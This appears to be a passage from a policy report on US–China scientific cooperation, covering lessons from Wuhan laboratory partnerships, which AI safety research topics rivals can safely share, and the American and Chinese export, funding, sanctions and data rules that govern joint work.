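The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a different sort of access, through a Beijing office that worked with Chinese officials on detecting outbreaks. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) uses the agency's own figures to show that the office's staff, most of them Chinese, fell from 47 to 14 by December 2019, just before the pandemic. The number of Americans fell from eight to three, and the programme for spotting new diseases lost all four of its Americans.

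Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, worked inside China's disease control agency, advising a programme that trains outbreak investigators. She left in 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020).

Much of the reduction was due to lost funding. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million to help countries detect new diseases, and that money ran out in 2019. The agency had already decided in early 2018 to concentrate on ten countries, not including China. About 200 health organisations asked the government to keep funding the programme, but the White House did not replace the money.

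Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, thought that Americans in the Beijing office might have given Washington earlier information about Covid-19. The opposing argument is that they could have gained little time, because a Wuhan doctor raised the alarm on 30 December 2019 and the national government declared an emergency on 20 January 2020, after local officials had accused him of spreading rumours. An American in Beijing might also have heard only what Chinese officials wanted to share.

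Nobody can settle this, but judging by the two dates, Washington could have gained at most about three weeks, and probably less. That could still have been valuable at the start of a pandemic, and even a small chance of it is worth a few salaries. Quick's job is the strongest example, because someone who works beside Chinese epidemiologists every day may hear things the epidemiologists wouldn't put in an official message.

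The two agencies have kept working together. The CDC says its China office still helps train Chinese epidemiologists, and that a recent workshop in Beijing drew more than 100 mentors from across the country.

### The origin of Covid-19

Nobody has established whether the virus spread to people from animals or escaped in a laboratory accident, and American intelligence agencies disagree about which is more likely. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* summarises their positions. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies favour a natural origin with low confidence, a term agencies use when their evidence is thin or contradictory. The FBI favours a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy favours one with low confidence, as the CIA has since January 2025.

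Political leaders in Washington have gone further. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact. In June 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* blamed American-funded research. *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) examined the documents published with that statement and found no intelligence assessment that supports it and no American-funded virus that became the pandemic virus. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that the dispute over what else Washington should release was still going on in November.

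The institute's director has said that the institute did not know of the virus before it received a patient's sample on 30 December 2019. In April 2020, French President Emmanuel Macron's office said that no factual evidence linked the pandemic to the French-designed laboratory, China Daily reported. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information.

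The notebooks that NIH asked for might contain evidence of an accident, or they might help to clear the institute.

### Which levers worked

France had the most control over resources it hadn't yet handed over. Chinese officials repeatedly asked for virus strains from the Lyon laboratory, but France's defence secretariat, its health authorities and INSERM, the national medical research institute, all refused. INSERM's head also wouldn't agree to new technical support, because France could no longer monitor how the Wuhan laboratory used it. These refusals worked because the strains and the experts were in France. Laske and Massey don't report any attempt to trade the strains for inspections. Such a trade would have been risky, because France couldn't have taken the viruses back if China had later sent the inspectors home.

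The building may be France's most lasting contribution to safety, because good containment protects the people outside whether or not French scientists are present. Raoul thought the laboratory seemed well designed but said he would need to see it operating to be sure.

Training also affects how researchers work after their foreign partners lose access to the laboratory. Shi Zhengli, the institute's best-known coronavirus researcher, trained in Lyon. When the outbreak began, she checked her laboratory's records for mistakes in handling samples, and said she was relieved to find that none of her viruses matched the new one. Any trainer would want her to check, although outsiders can't verify what she found. Nine trainees were also too few, since American diplomats reported in January 2018 that the new laboratory had "a serious shortage" of the trained people it needed to operate safely.

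Early contact produced information for as long as both sides wanted it. Americans learned what the institute was studying through EcoHealth's regular visits, calls and reports. The weak point was that NIH did little with the information it had.

Audits, access to records and joint staffing all failed because each needed Chinese permission when it mattered. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that oversight of foreign partners depends on their cooperation, and that political problems in the host country can hinder it. The people who signed the contract may not be the ones who decide. Outsiders don't know whether the institute's scientists chose to withhold the notebooks or someone above them did.

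A funder can reduce this problem by collecting records before a dispute begins. NIH could have asked for copies of important notebooks with each annual report, before it released the next year's money. The institute might have refused, but NIH would have learned that in 2015 instead of 2021 and could have stopped paying then.

Joint staffing can work where both sides want it. The 2004 agreement with France also led to the Institut Pasteur of Shanghai, which studied infectious diseases and had two directors, one from each side. The partners ended the joint arrangement in 2023. Global Times reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had told *Nature* it was looking for other ways to collaborate. A scientist who had helped run the Shanghai institute said people in China had once regarded it as a model.

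### Did cutting ties make things worse?

Defenders of these partnerships can reply that ending them also ended whatever knowledge outsiders had of the laboratories' work. EcoHealth's staff told the auditors that they were in frequent contact with the institute, by phone and email, until NIH cancelled the grant in April 2020, a few months into the pandemic. NIH asked for an inspection and for notebooks only after it had cut off the one American group with regular access.

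Much of the evidence that critics cite comes from the institute's foreign ties. NIH learned about the disputed virus experiment from a progress report that the grant required. The American diplomats who warned about untrained staff had been in contact with the institute's leaders. If the United States had never funded or visited the institute, the research might have gone ahead anyway, and foreigners would know less about it.

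Critics reasonably reply that the contact that continued until April 2020 produced no laboratory notebooks. The auditors blamed the institute's lack of cooperation after the outbreak, which more American money might not have changed. Access that the host can cut off in a crisis is much less useful than it seems in quiet years, and it may falsely reassure a funder. France got a joint programme that barely existed in return for a capability it can't take back.

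The case for keeping ties is therefore stronger for training disease investigators than for funding risky experiments. Training costs little, adds little to anyone's ability to make a virus more dangerous, and may bring early news of an outbreak. Funding risky experiments is much harder to justify when the funder can't inspect them. The pressure on both kinds of work has increased since the pandemic. Zha Daojiong, a professor of international studies at Peking University, wrote in *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate* (South China Morning Post) that Chinese scientists and regulators feared they were losing the room for normal collaboration on biosafety. He suggested starting with accident prevention because it is less sensitive than deliberate misuse. In Wuhan, though, accident prevention also became sensitive once people suspected that an accident had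 already happened.

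## Which safety research can rivals share?

France and the United States had little control over what they had already handed over in Wuhan. Researchers who work with a rival on AI safety have a similar problem, because nobody can take back an idea once the other side knows it, so they need to choose the subject carefully before they start. The safest choices are written standards that cover what both sides already know, and methods for checking each other's claims. Detailed test material about weapons is among the riskiest to share.

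### What American and Chinese researchers already share

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety and kept that place through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

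The United States and China both publish a great deal on AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a page of data from Georgetown University, lists 11,829 safety papers with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese one. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. Researchers cite the Chinese papers less, about 36 times each compared with 48 for the American ones.

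These counts cover much more than catastrophic risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory says in *Still a drop in the bucket* that it defines safety very broadly, uses a machine-learning model to pick out papers, and misses those published only in Chinese. Its Chinese total averages about 94 papers a month, roughly six times Concordia AI's count for frontier AI safety alone. Bucknall and colleagues took their co-authorship figures from the observatory, so much of the collaboration they found probably concerns everyday reliability rather than loss of control.

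Joint work may also be shrinking. The share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links to less collaboration between China and the United States. The amount of collaboration also varies by subject. In research on bias in AI, *Whose fairness?* (2026) ranks China only fourth among American researchers' partners, with 13 joint papers, behind Britain (29), Canada (17) and Germany (14).

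Academics mostly choose foreign partners for their expertise. Official guidance is to check a collaborator's identity and military links, but Bucknall and colleagues found that the guidance seldom covers the particular technology involved. A computer scientist can follow all of it and still not know whether a test for deception is safer to share than a test for hacking.

### Four tests for a joint project

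Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking whether a joint safety project could:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide;
- improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own;
- expose sensitive information about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks;
- give a hostile partner a way to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A government that wants to stay ahead will care most about how much a project helps its rival relative to itself. Someone who fears frontier AI regardless of who builds it should worry more about how much the project advances AI worldwide, since a project that helps both sides equally can still make everyone less safe.

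The team applied these tests to four areas: verification (ways to confirm claims about an AI system or the computing behind it), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared software and computing power), and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how safe they are).

| Area | Worldwide capabilities | Rival's relative gain | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
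|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Infrastructure got the worst rating because it has so many uses. A shared computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. But some infrastructure is almost harmless, such as the British institute's testing software, which Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses. No area was rated above moderate risk, and the team doesn't tell rivals to avoid the two riskier areas.

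The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom listed a Chinese institution. The researchers consider cooperation largely from the perspective of a country in the lead. A Chinese laboratory might worry more that candid test results would give Washington a reason for new restrictions. The researchers also didn't compare benefits, so a topic can rate well in the table because cooperating on it would achieve little.

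The risk of sharing research depends on how closely the two sides work together as well as on the subject. Two laboratories that each run their own tests for deception and compare totals reveal very little. A laboratory that lets the other's staff test an unreleased model risks much more. Even testing each other's public models is difficult for American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do so in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

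### Example: a shared form for test results

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory agree on a form for reporting safety tests. Testers record which version of the model they tested, what tools it could use, how many attempts it had, how hard they tried to get its best performance, whether it seemed to recognise the test, and whether the result crossed an agreed threshold. Such details matter because a model can do much better with more tools or more attempts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also calls for evaluators to document the system's configuration and the test set-up.

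The blank form passes all four tests. Both laboratories already run evaluations, so writing down how to report them doesn't improve anyone's models, and neither side accesses the other's systems.

Some of what the laboratories write on the form could help their rivals. Techniques for getting a model's best performance also work outside tests. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. The form should therefore ask how much effort the testers put into getting the model's best performance, but not which exact instructions they used. A rival could also learn what an unreleased model can do from a high score on a hacking test, so the laboratories might report only whether the score was above or below the threshold.

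Either country could still push for a threshold that suits its own companies. States and companies have long used international standards for advantage, though Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of the standard-setting process the exception. A larger weakness is that either laboratory could fill in the form dishonestly.

### Example: a way to verify compliance

Suppose both governments promise that no company will train a model with more than a set amount of computing power before outsiders have reviewed its safety plan. No such agreement exists. If it did, each side would want to check it without seeing the other's models or data. One possible method combines several ideas from the research:

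1. The developer declares how much computing a training run will use.
2. A tamper-resistant device attached to the chips records how much it does use.
3. An inspector compares the record with the declaration and sees nothing else.
4. Spot checks on chip shipments help to find data centres that nobody declared.

Joint research on this method passes both tests about capabilities, because counting computations doesn't make a model better and the two sides can decide in advance which facts to reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty similarly agreed in advance on what they could observe. They could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

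The risk of revealing sensitive information depends on the recorder's design. Building it into the chip would require detailed knowledge of chip technology, which the United States tries to keep from China. A separate device that works with any chip could avoid this. Inspectors might also learn about a data centre's security. A partner could also do harm by hiding a flaw in the device in order to cheat later. The researchers could reduce that danger by publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults in it.

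A joint project can be safe without leading to an agreement. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, thinks China is reluctant to accept the transparency and restraint that arms control needs, and may see proposed deals as a covert way to hold it back. Forms of cooperation that have already been demonstrated, such as DNA screening, also need much less checking than arms control does. The case for starting joint research now is that verification technology is immature, and governments can't rely on promises they can't check. American and Soviet scientists worked together on measuring nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

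### Example: a test set for biological misuse

A common set of questions measuring how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon would let the laboratories compare models directly, but it fails the test on sensitive information. Specialists would have to write questions about the steps that matter to an attacker, and the answer key could help someone carry them out.

Sharing tests of dangerous capabilities could also give a rival a relative advantage, because a developer could use the scores to train a more dangerous model. It would probably do little for AI capabilities in general. Laboratories have limited opportunity to do harm if they exchange only questions, and more if they get access to each other's models. Sharing the questions also makes the test less reliable, since a model that has seen them in training may get a misleading score.

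Without sharing the questions themselves, the laboratories could still agree on categories of danger, how experts should mark answers, and what score should lead to extra safeguards. Each could then write its own questions and report the results on the common form. Researchers have also built early versions of secure computing environments that keep test questions private, an idea similar to SecureDNA's scrambled database.

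Filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data raise the same difficulty, because a precise filter contains a description of what is dangerous. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists shared filters of this kind among its priorities. Laboratories could explain how they built their filters without sharing the detailed list of what they exclude.

### Other ways to choose topics

A project can be technically safe and still fail because the two governments want different things. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, therefore looked for agreement. They compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI policy and company governance, then set aside subjects that were too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. They matched the remaining topics to the people best placed to discuss them:

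| Who | Topics |
|---|---|
| Governments | Testing models for dangerous capabilities, keeping those capabilities from non-state actors |
| Governments and companies, in standards bodies | Reliability, robustness, deliberate attempts to make models fail |
| Industry groups | Ways to show where a piece of content came from |
| Track 2 dialogues | New approaches to safety on which American and Chinese views may overlap |

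Official documents show what each side is willing to put in writing, but the two sides can use similar words for different aims. Kimmel points out that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. The word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which is a problem for any method that matches texts.

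Kimmel asked people with experience of the talks instead. In 2026, seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from Track 2 dialogues or AI safety, rated twelve topics from 1 to 5. They scored each for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for its value in reducing serious risks. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Four topics led on feasibility and value combined:

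- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could enable;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The poll is small, Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, and all the former officials were American. But their pessimism has a basis in experience. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call on a crisis line, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. The 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets by hacking depended on proving intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. A channel for AI incidents could fail for either reason.

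The poll is compatible with Bucknall and colleagues' ranking, even though biological threats come near the top of the poll and biological tests would come near the bottom of their ranking. Officials can agree that terrorists shouldn't get help from AI, and compare their safeguards, without exchanging any test questions. In May 2026, according to Semafor, Bessent said talks would focus on a similar subject, keeping AI models away from non-state actors. The same distinction applies to software flaws. A list of unfixed flaws is also a list of ways to attack, so the two countries could safely agree on principles for reporting flaws long before they exchanged the flaws themselves.

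The Singapore Consensus has the widest participation of these efforts. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in a personal capacity. The Consensus compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Its first example of a shared interest is a carefully defined risk threshold. It also calls for shared incident reporting, and for hardware that would let companies or governments prove they are keeping commitments without revealing secrets. However, it lists priorities for the whole field, and including a subject doesn't mean rivals can safely work on it together.

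These sources aren't independent. Saad Siddiqui co-led both the study of risks and the comparison of documents, and Kimmel took some of the poll's topics from that comparison. The Singapore contributors cite the study of risks when they describe areas of shared interest, and one of their lead writers, Sören Mindermann, helped write that study. The common preference for standards and verification is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it.

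### Permissive action links

Supporters of cooperation often cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an accidental or unauthorised launch by either side could have been disastrous for both. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early versions were simple enough that the Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

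Cooperation with China on these locks went less well, although conditions seemed to favour it. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, attributes this to a lack of the earlier contact between experts that American and Soviet specialists had. The United States and China did cooperate on nuclear science and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as "eager to learn", so a general lack of Chinese interest is an unlikely explanation. Contact on civil subjects evidently didn't give the two governments enough trust to discuss the weapons.

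RAND draws the lesson for AI that experts should meet before their governments need them. This part of the comparison is convincing because relationships take years to build and meetings can begin with subjects that reveal very little.

The comparison is weaker for the technology itself. The Americans had a working lock, whereas nobody has a reliable way to control a highly capable AI model. The lock was also separate from the explosive and added nothing to its power, while AI developers often make a model safer through the same training that makes it more useful. Armies kept their nuclear weapons under guard, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

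Protecting the weights of closed models from theft might be a closer equivalent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret. Like the engineers who designed the nuclear locks, an American who helped a Chinese company keep its weights from criminals would make an accident or theft less likely without making the technology more powerful. American intelligence agencies might object, since better security would keep them out too. Such help would also do nothing for the many Chinese models whose weights are already public.

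### Do safety methods help a rival catch up?

Critics object that most safety methods, such as training on people's ratings, also make models more useful. RAND gives other examples. A developer can use a test for hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, has in a few cases inspired designs that need less computing power. Those designs help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips, without making models safer.

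A safety method can be dangerous even if it adds no new ability, because people may trust a more controllable system with more important jobs. American officials similarly feared that the better control provided by nuclear locks would encourage Pakistan's army to keep its weapons closer to readiness. RAND fears that militaries could adopt AI that is somewhat safer but still unreliable, and that this could start a crisis. The Singapore contributors promote research on reliable AI agents partly to speed up adoption, which gives critics some support.

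One reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. Researchers use models of technology races to study whether such a lead would matter.

Much of this research is already public. A Chinese laboratory can read a paper on training from human ratings without meeting anyone who wrote it, so refusing to discuss the paper protects very little. The case against sharing is much stronger for unpublished methods, practical advice on making a published method work, or access to an unreleased model.

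Some safety methods also do little for capability or even reduce it. Moonshot's filtering of its training data, for example, lowered its model's hacking score. Guest and Williams suggest sharing methods that keep several AI systems safe when they interact, discourage a model from seeking too much influence, or detect unusual behaviour. They would also share details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned model evade oversight. These subjects are closer to loss of control than most of the subjects that did well in Kimmel's poll. But none is free of risk, because a system that detects its own unusual behaviour would also be more dependable for an army.

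RAND concludes that governments should probably avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from such talks, since all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. The advice is sensible for most AI methods, but it goes too far if it also rules out research on verification, because governments could then agree on red lines and have no way to tell whether the other side has crossed one.

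## What do American and Chinese rules allow?

An American and a Chinese university can legally test a published AI model together and publish their methods. Most of that work needs no permit from either government. The partners are much more likely to need one if money, equipment or people cross the border, if they keep some of the work secret, or if they study hacking or dangerous pathogens. Both countries changed important rules in 2026. This section is not legal advice, and a university should check the current rules with its lawyers before it starts.

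### American controls on knowledge and chips

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. The ones that matter most to AI researchers are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces. An American professor can break these rules by showing controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen in a California laboratory. This counts as an export to China, called a deemed export, unless the Chinese citizen is a permanent resident of the United States or has asylum there.

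The rule mostly doesn't cover open science. The regulations don't apply to published information, and a manuscript counts as published once its authors send it to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers intending to make it public. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

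The exemption covers only what the research produces, not a controlled machine or a company's confidential designs that someone brings into the project. A sponsor may read a draft to check for its own trade secrets, but the exemption ends if the sponsor can veto the paper.

This is awkward for researchers who test whether a model can help make weapons, because they need to keep their questions secret. If the partners agree to keep them secret, that part of the work may no longer count as fundamental research. They wouldn't automatically need a licence, since most ordinary software can go to China without one, but they would have to check each item they share.

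The rules also depend on who the partner is. Americans need a licence to send almost anything the regulations cover, including ordinary unpublished software, to a company or institute on the Commerce Department's entity list. They can still read papers from a listed institute, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and send it published ones. Since 2022, the department has also let Americans share some technology with listed organisations when working on published technical standards, so standards are one of the easier subjects to work on together.

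It can be hard to tell whether a partner is covered. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to any company in which listed entities together hold at least half. Washington suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce. Anyone planning to work with a Chinese company should find out who owns it and whether the rule is back in force.

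American rules control chips more tightly than ideas. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that rules from 2022 and 2023 restricted the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and that a later rule added a type of fast memory. In June 2026, the Commerce Department said that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Academic Jobs' *US Export Curbs Prompt China to Redesign AI Chip Industry* (2026). The rules are less settled on whether Americans can let a Chinese partner use American chips over the internet. In 2025, the department warned that this could require a licence if the American knew that the partner would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

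The rules on models have changed most. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open-weight models and closed ones trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). The department had lifted the order by early July, as a Shenzhen city government trade bulletin noted.

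A joint test of a closed American model could therefore become illegal halfway through. An open-weight model is a safer choice, because both partners can keep their own copy. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the broader trend under Trump is towards a worldwide licensing system in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models.

### Conditions on American money

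Research security rules aim to stop foreign governments from exploiting scientific collaboration. In the United States, most of these rules are conditions of federal grants. Scientists who apply must disclose foreign jobs, funding and affiliations, and can lose the grant for hiding them. Universities must also report large foreign gifts and contracts.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federal research funding. Roughly, these are programmes run by a foreign state that reward researchers for improper acts, such as handing over intellectual property or concealing a second job. The act still allows joint projects, conferences and publications that involve an open exchange of scientific information. An American professor can write a paper with someone at Tsinghua, but should be very careful about accepting a paid post there.

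The Pentagon keeps a separate list, known as the 1286 list, of foreign institutions that it considers a research security risk. In August 2026, it told 30 universities to audit all their work with institutions on the list, according to another of the Shenzhen bulletins. A professor whose laboratory takes military money may therefore have to explain a collaboration that another funder would ignore.

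Sending federal money to a Chinese partner is harder. In May 2025, the National Institutes of Health stopped making new grants that let an American institution pass money to a foreign one. It announced a replacement in which the foreign partner receives its own linked award, which would give the agency the direct relationship it lacked with the Wuhan laboratory.

The same month, President Trump signed an order on biological research that goes further. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. The order also covers other life-science research in those countries that could reasonably threaten public health or national security. An institution that breaks the rules can lose access to federal life-science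 grants for up to five years. The order doesn't make privately funded research a crime.

The BIOSECURE provisions, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, bar federal agencies and their grant recipients from spending federal money on equipment or services from certain "biotechnology companies of concern". The ban takes effect in stages, and the White House budget office had a year to publish the list of companies. The Chinese genomics company BGI is an obvious candidate because the Pentagon has already named it a Chinese military company. If BGI is listed, a laboratory could be barred from using federal grant money to pay it to sequence DNA, but the laboratory's scientists could still write a paper with BGI's researchers.

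A separate American rule covers human genetic data. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has barred most transfers to China of genomic data on more than 100 Americans. Federally funded research is exempt, but the NIH has closed its restricted databases to Chinese institutions.

### Visas and the science agreement

In 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology, and President Biden kept the ban. In May 2025, the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including some in sensitive fields. Trump later said that 600,000 of them were welcome. A Chinese computer scientist from an ordinary university may well get a visa, but organisers should have an online option ready for anyone who doesn't.

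The two governments also have a science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 for five years and limited it to basic research, which leaves out critical and emerging technologies. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says the new version adds terms on research safeguards, data and intellectual property, and still covers public health, environmental science and disaster prevention. Universities don't need the agreement to work together. It mostly provides a framework for government agencies, so its narrower scope matters less to two professors testing a language model than to a federal laboratory.

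### Sanctions lists at conferences

Conference organisers have their own worries about US sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions office keeps several lists with very different restrictions. Americans may do almost no business with the people and companies on the strictest one, the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Another list, which includes Huawei and the facial-recognition company SenseTime, only stops Americans from investing in the companies' shares and bonds, and doesn't apply to research papers.

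NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, confused the two in 2026. Its handbook, published on 23 March, said that NeurIPS would not accept papers from sanctioned institutions and linked to a search tool that covers the milder lists as well as the SDN list. This appeared to exclude Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) notes that the stakes were high because China had overtaken the United States the year before in the number of papers presented at the conference.

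The China Computer Federation objected two days later. It asked Chinese scientists not to submit or review papers, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. On 27 March, NeurIPS apologised and corrected the link. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required.

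The rule now bars only SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe to represent or be affiliated with one. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that peer review, editing and publishing all count as services, which Americans may not provide to SDNs. Researchers at companies on the milder lists can submit papers.

The Chinese response continued despite the correction. On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology, a large official body, stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference. It also said it would not count papers from NeurIPS 2026 when scientists applied for its programmes. It had not changed its position by mid-April. A Chinese scientist can publish there legally but may get less credit for it at home. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

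The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made a similar mistake in 2019, when it stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the company went on the entity list. It soon reversed itself, after the Commerce Department said this wasn't necessary. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) describes an earlier case, in 2004, when the Treasury dropped its own requirement that journals get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran and Cuba.

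Conference organisers are likely to keep interpreting sanctions too broadly, because doing so risks brief public criticism, while interpreting them too narrowly risks prosecution. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, sensibly suggested that conferences say publicly whether they have asked the Treasury for exemptions.

### Chinese rules on biology, data and foreign groups

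China controls biological samples and data more strictly than most other research material. Under its rules on human genetic resources, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese people's tissue, cells or genetic data, or send them abroad. They have to work with a Chinese institution, which must take a real part in the research and share the results. Joint projects generally need government approval, although some clinical trials need only a filing. Sending samples abroad requires separate permission. The Chinese institution has to notify the health authorities and give them a copy of any genetic data it shares with a foreign partner, and a large set of genomes may also need a security review.

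The Biosecurity Law also requires that high-risk and medium-risk biotechnology research in China be carried out by an organisation legally established there, which must first get approval or file the project with the authorities. A foreign university can join such a project but can't run it alone.

The data rules restrict computer scientists less. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before anyone sends abroad personal information about very large numbers of people or "important data", which officials define sector by sector. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China exempted data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A table of an AI model's test scores clearly qualifies, but transcripts of conversations with named volunteers don't, though a small study might qualify under a separate exemption.

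Foreign non-profit groups face much more supervision in China than universities do. Since 2017, they have had to either register an office with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or have a Chinese partner file each temporary activity in advance. Chinese organisations may not accept money from a foreign group that has done neither. Other rules cover exchanges between universities, hospitals and scientific research institutes. An American AI safety non-profit that does technical research could argue that it is a research institute, but it would be unwise to pay for a workshop in Beijing on that assumption. Holding the event at a Chinese university that handles the filing is safer.

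Staff at Chinese public universities also usually need their employer's permission to go abroad. In early 2025, news organisations reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The government hasn't published a rule on who is affected, so a foreign host can't look up whether a guest will be allowed to leave. It is considerate to ask privately and early, and to accept a vague refusal.

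### China's AI export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed its own controls on AI technology. The notice from the commerce and science ministries, 商务部 (2026), would add 40 technologies to the list of technologies that Chinese organisations may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. RANE reports that officials were discussing such controls with AI companies by early July, less than a month after Washington's order on Anthropic's models.

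The table combines the notice, the commerce ministry spokesperson's published answers and the thresholds given in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

| Proposed treatment | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Export barred | Technology for using AI to write and mutate malicious code; models trained on what China calls its "core data" and offered as a service; technology related to pathogens |
| Licence needed | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with at least two trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten on public tests; AI tools that help to find software flaws; the most advanced AI agents |
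| Automatic licence | Releasing AI technology as open source; joint research that uses foreign resources; work on international standards |
| No control | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection |

The spokesperson said an automatic licence would let an exporter go ahead almost as soon as it applied. The ministry also promised easier terms for members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai that July.

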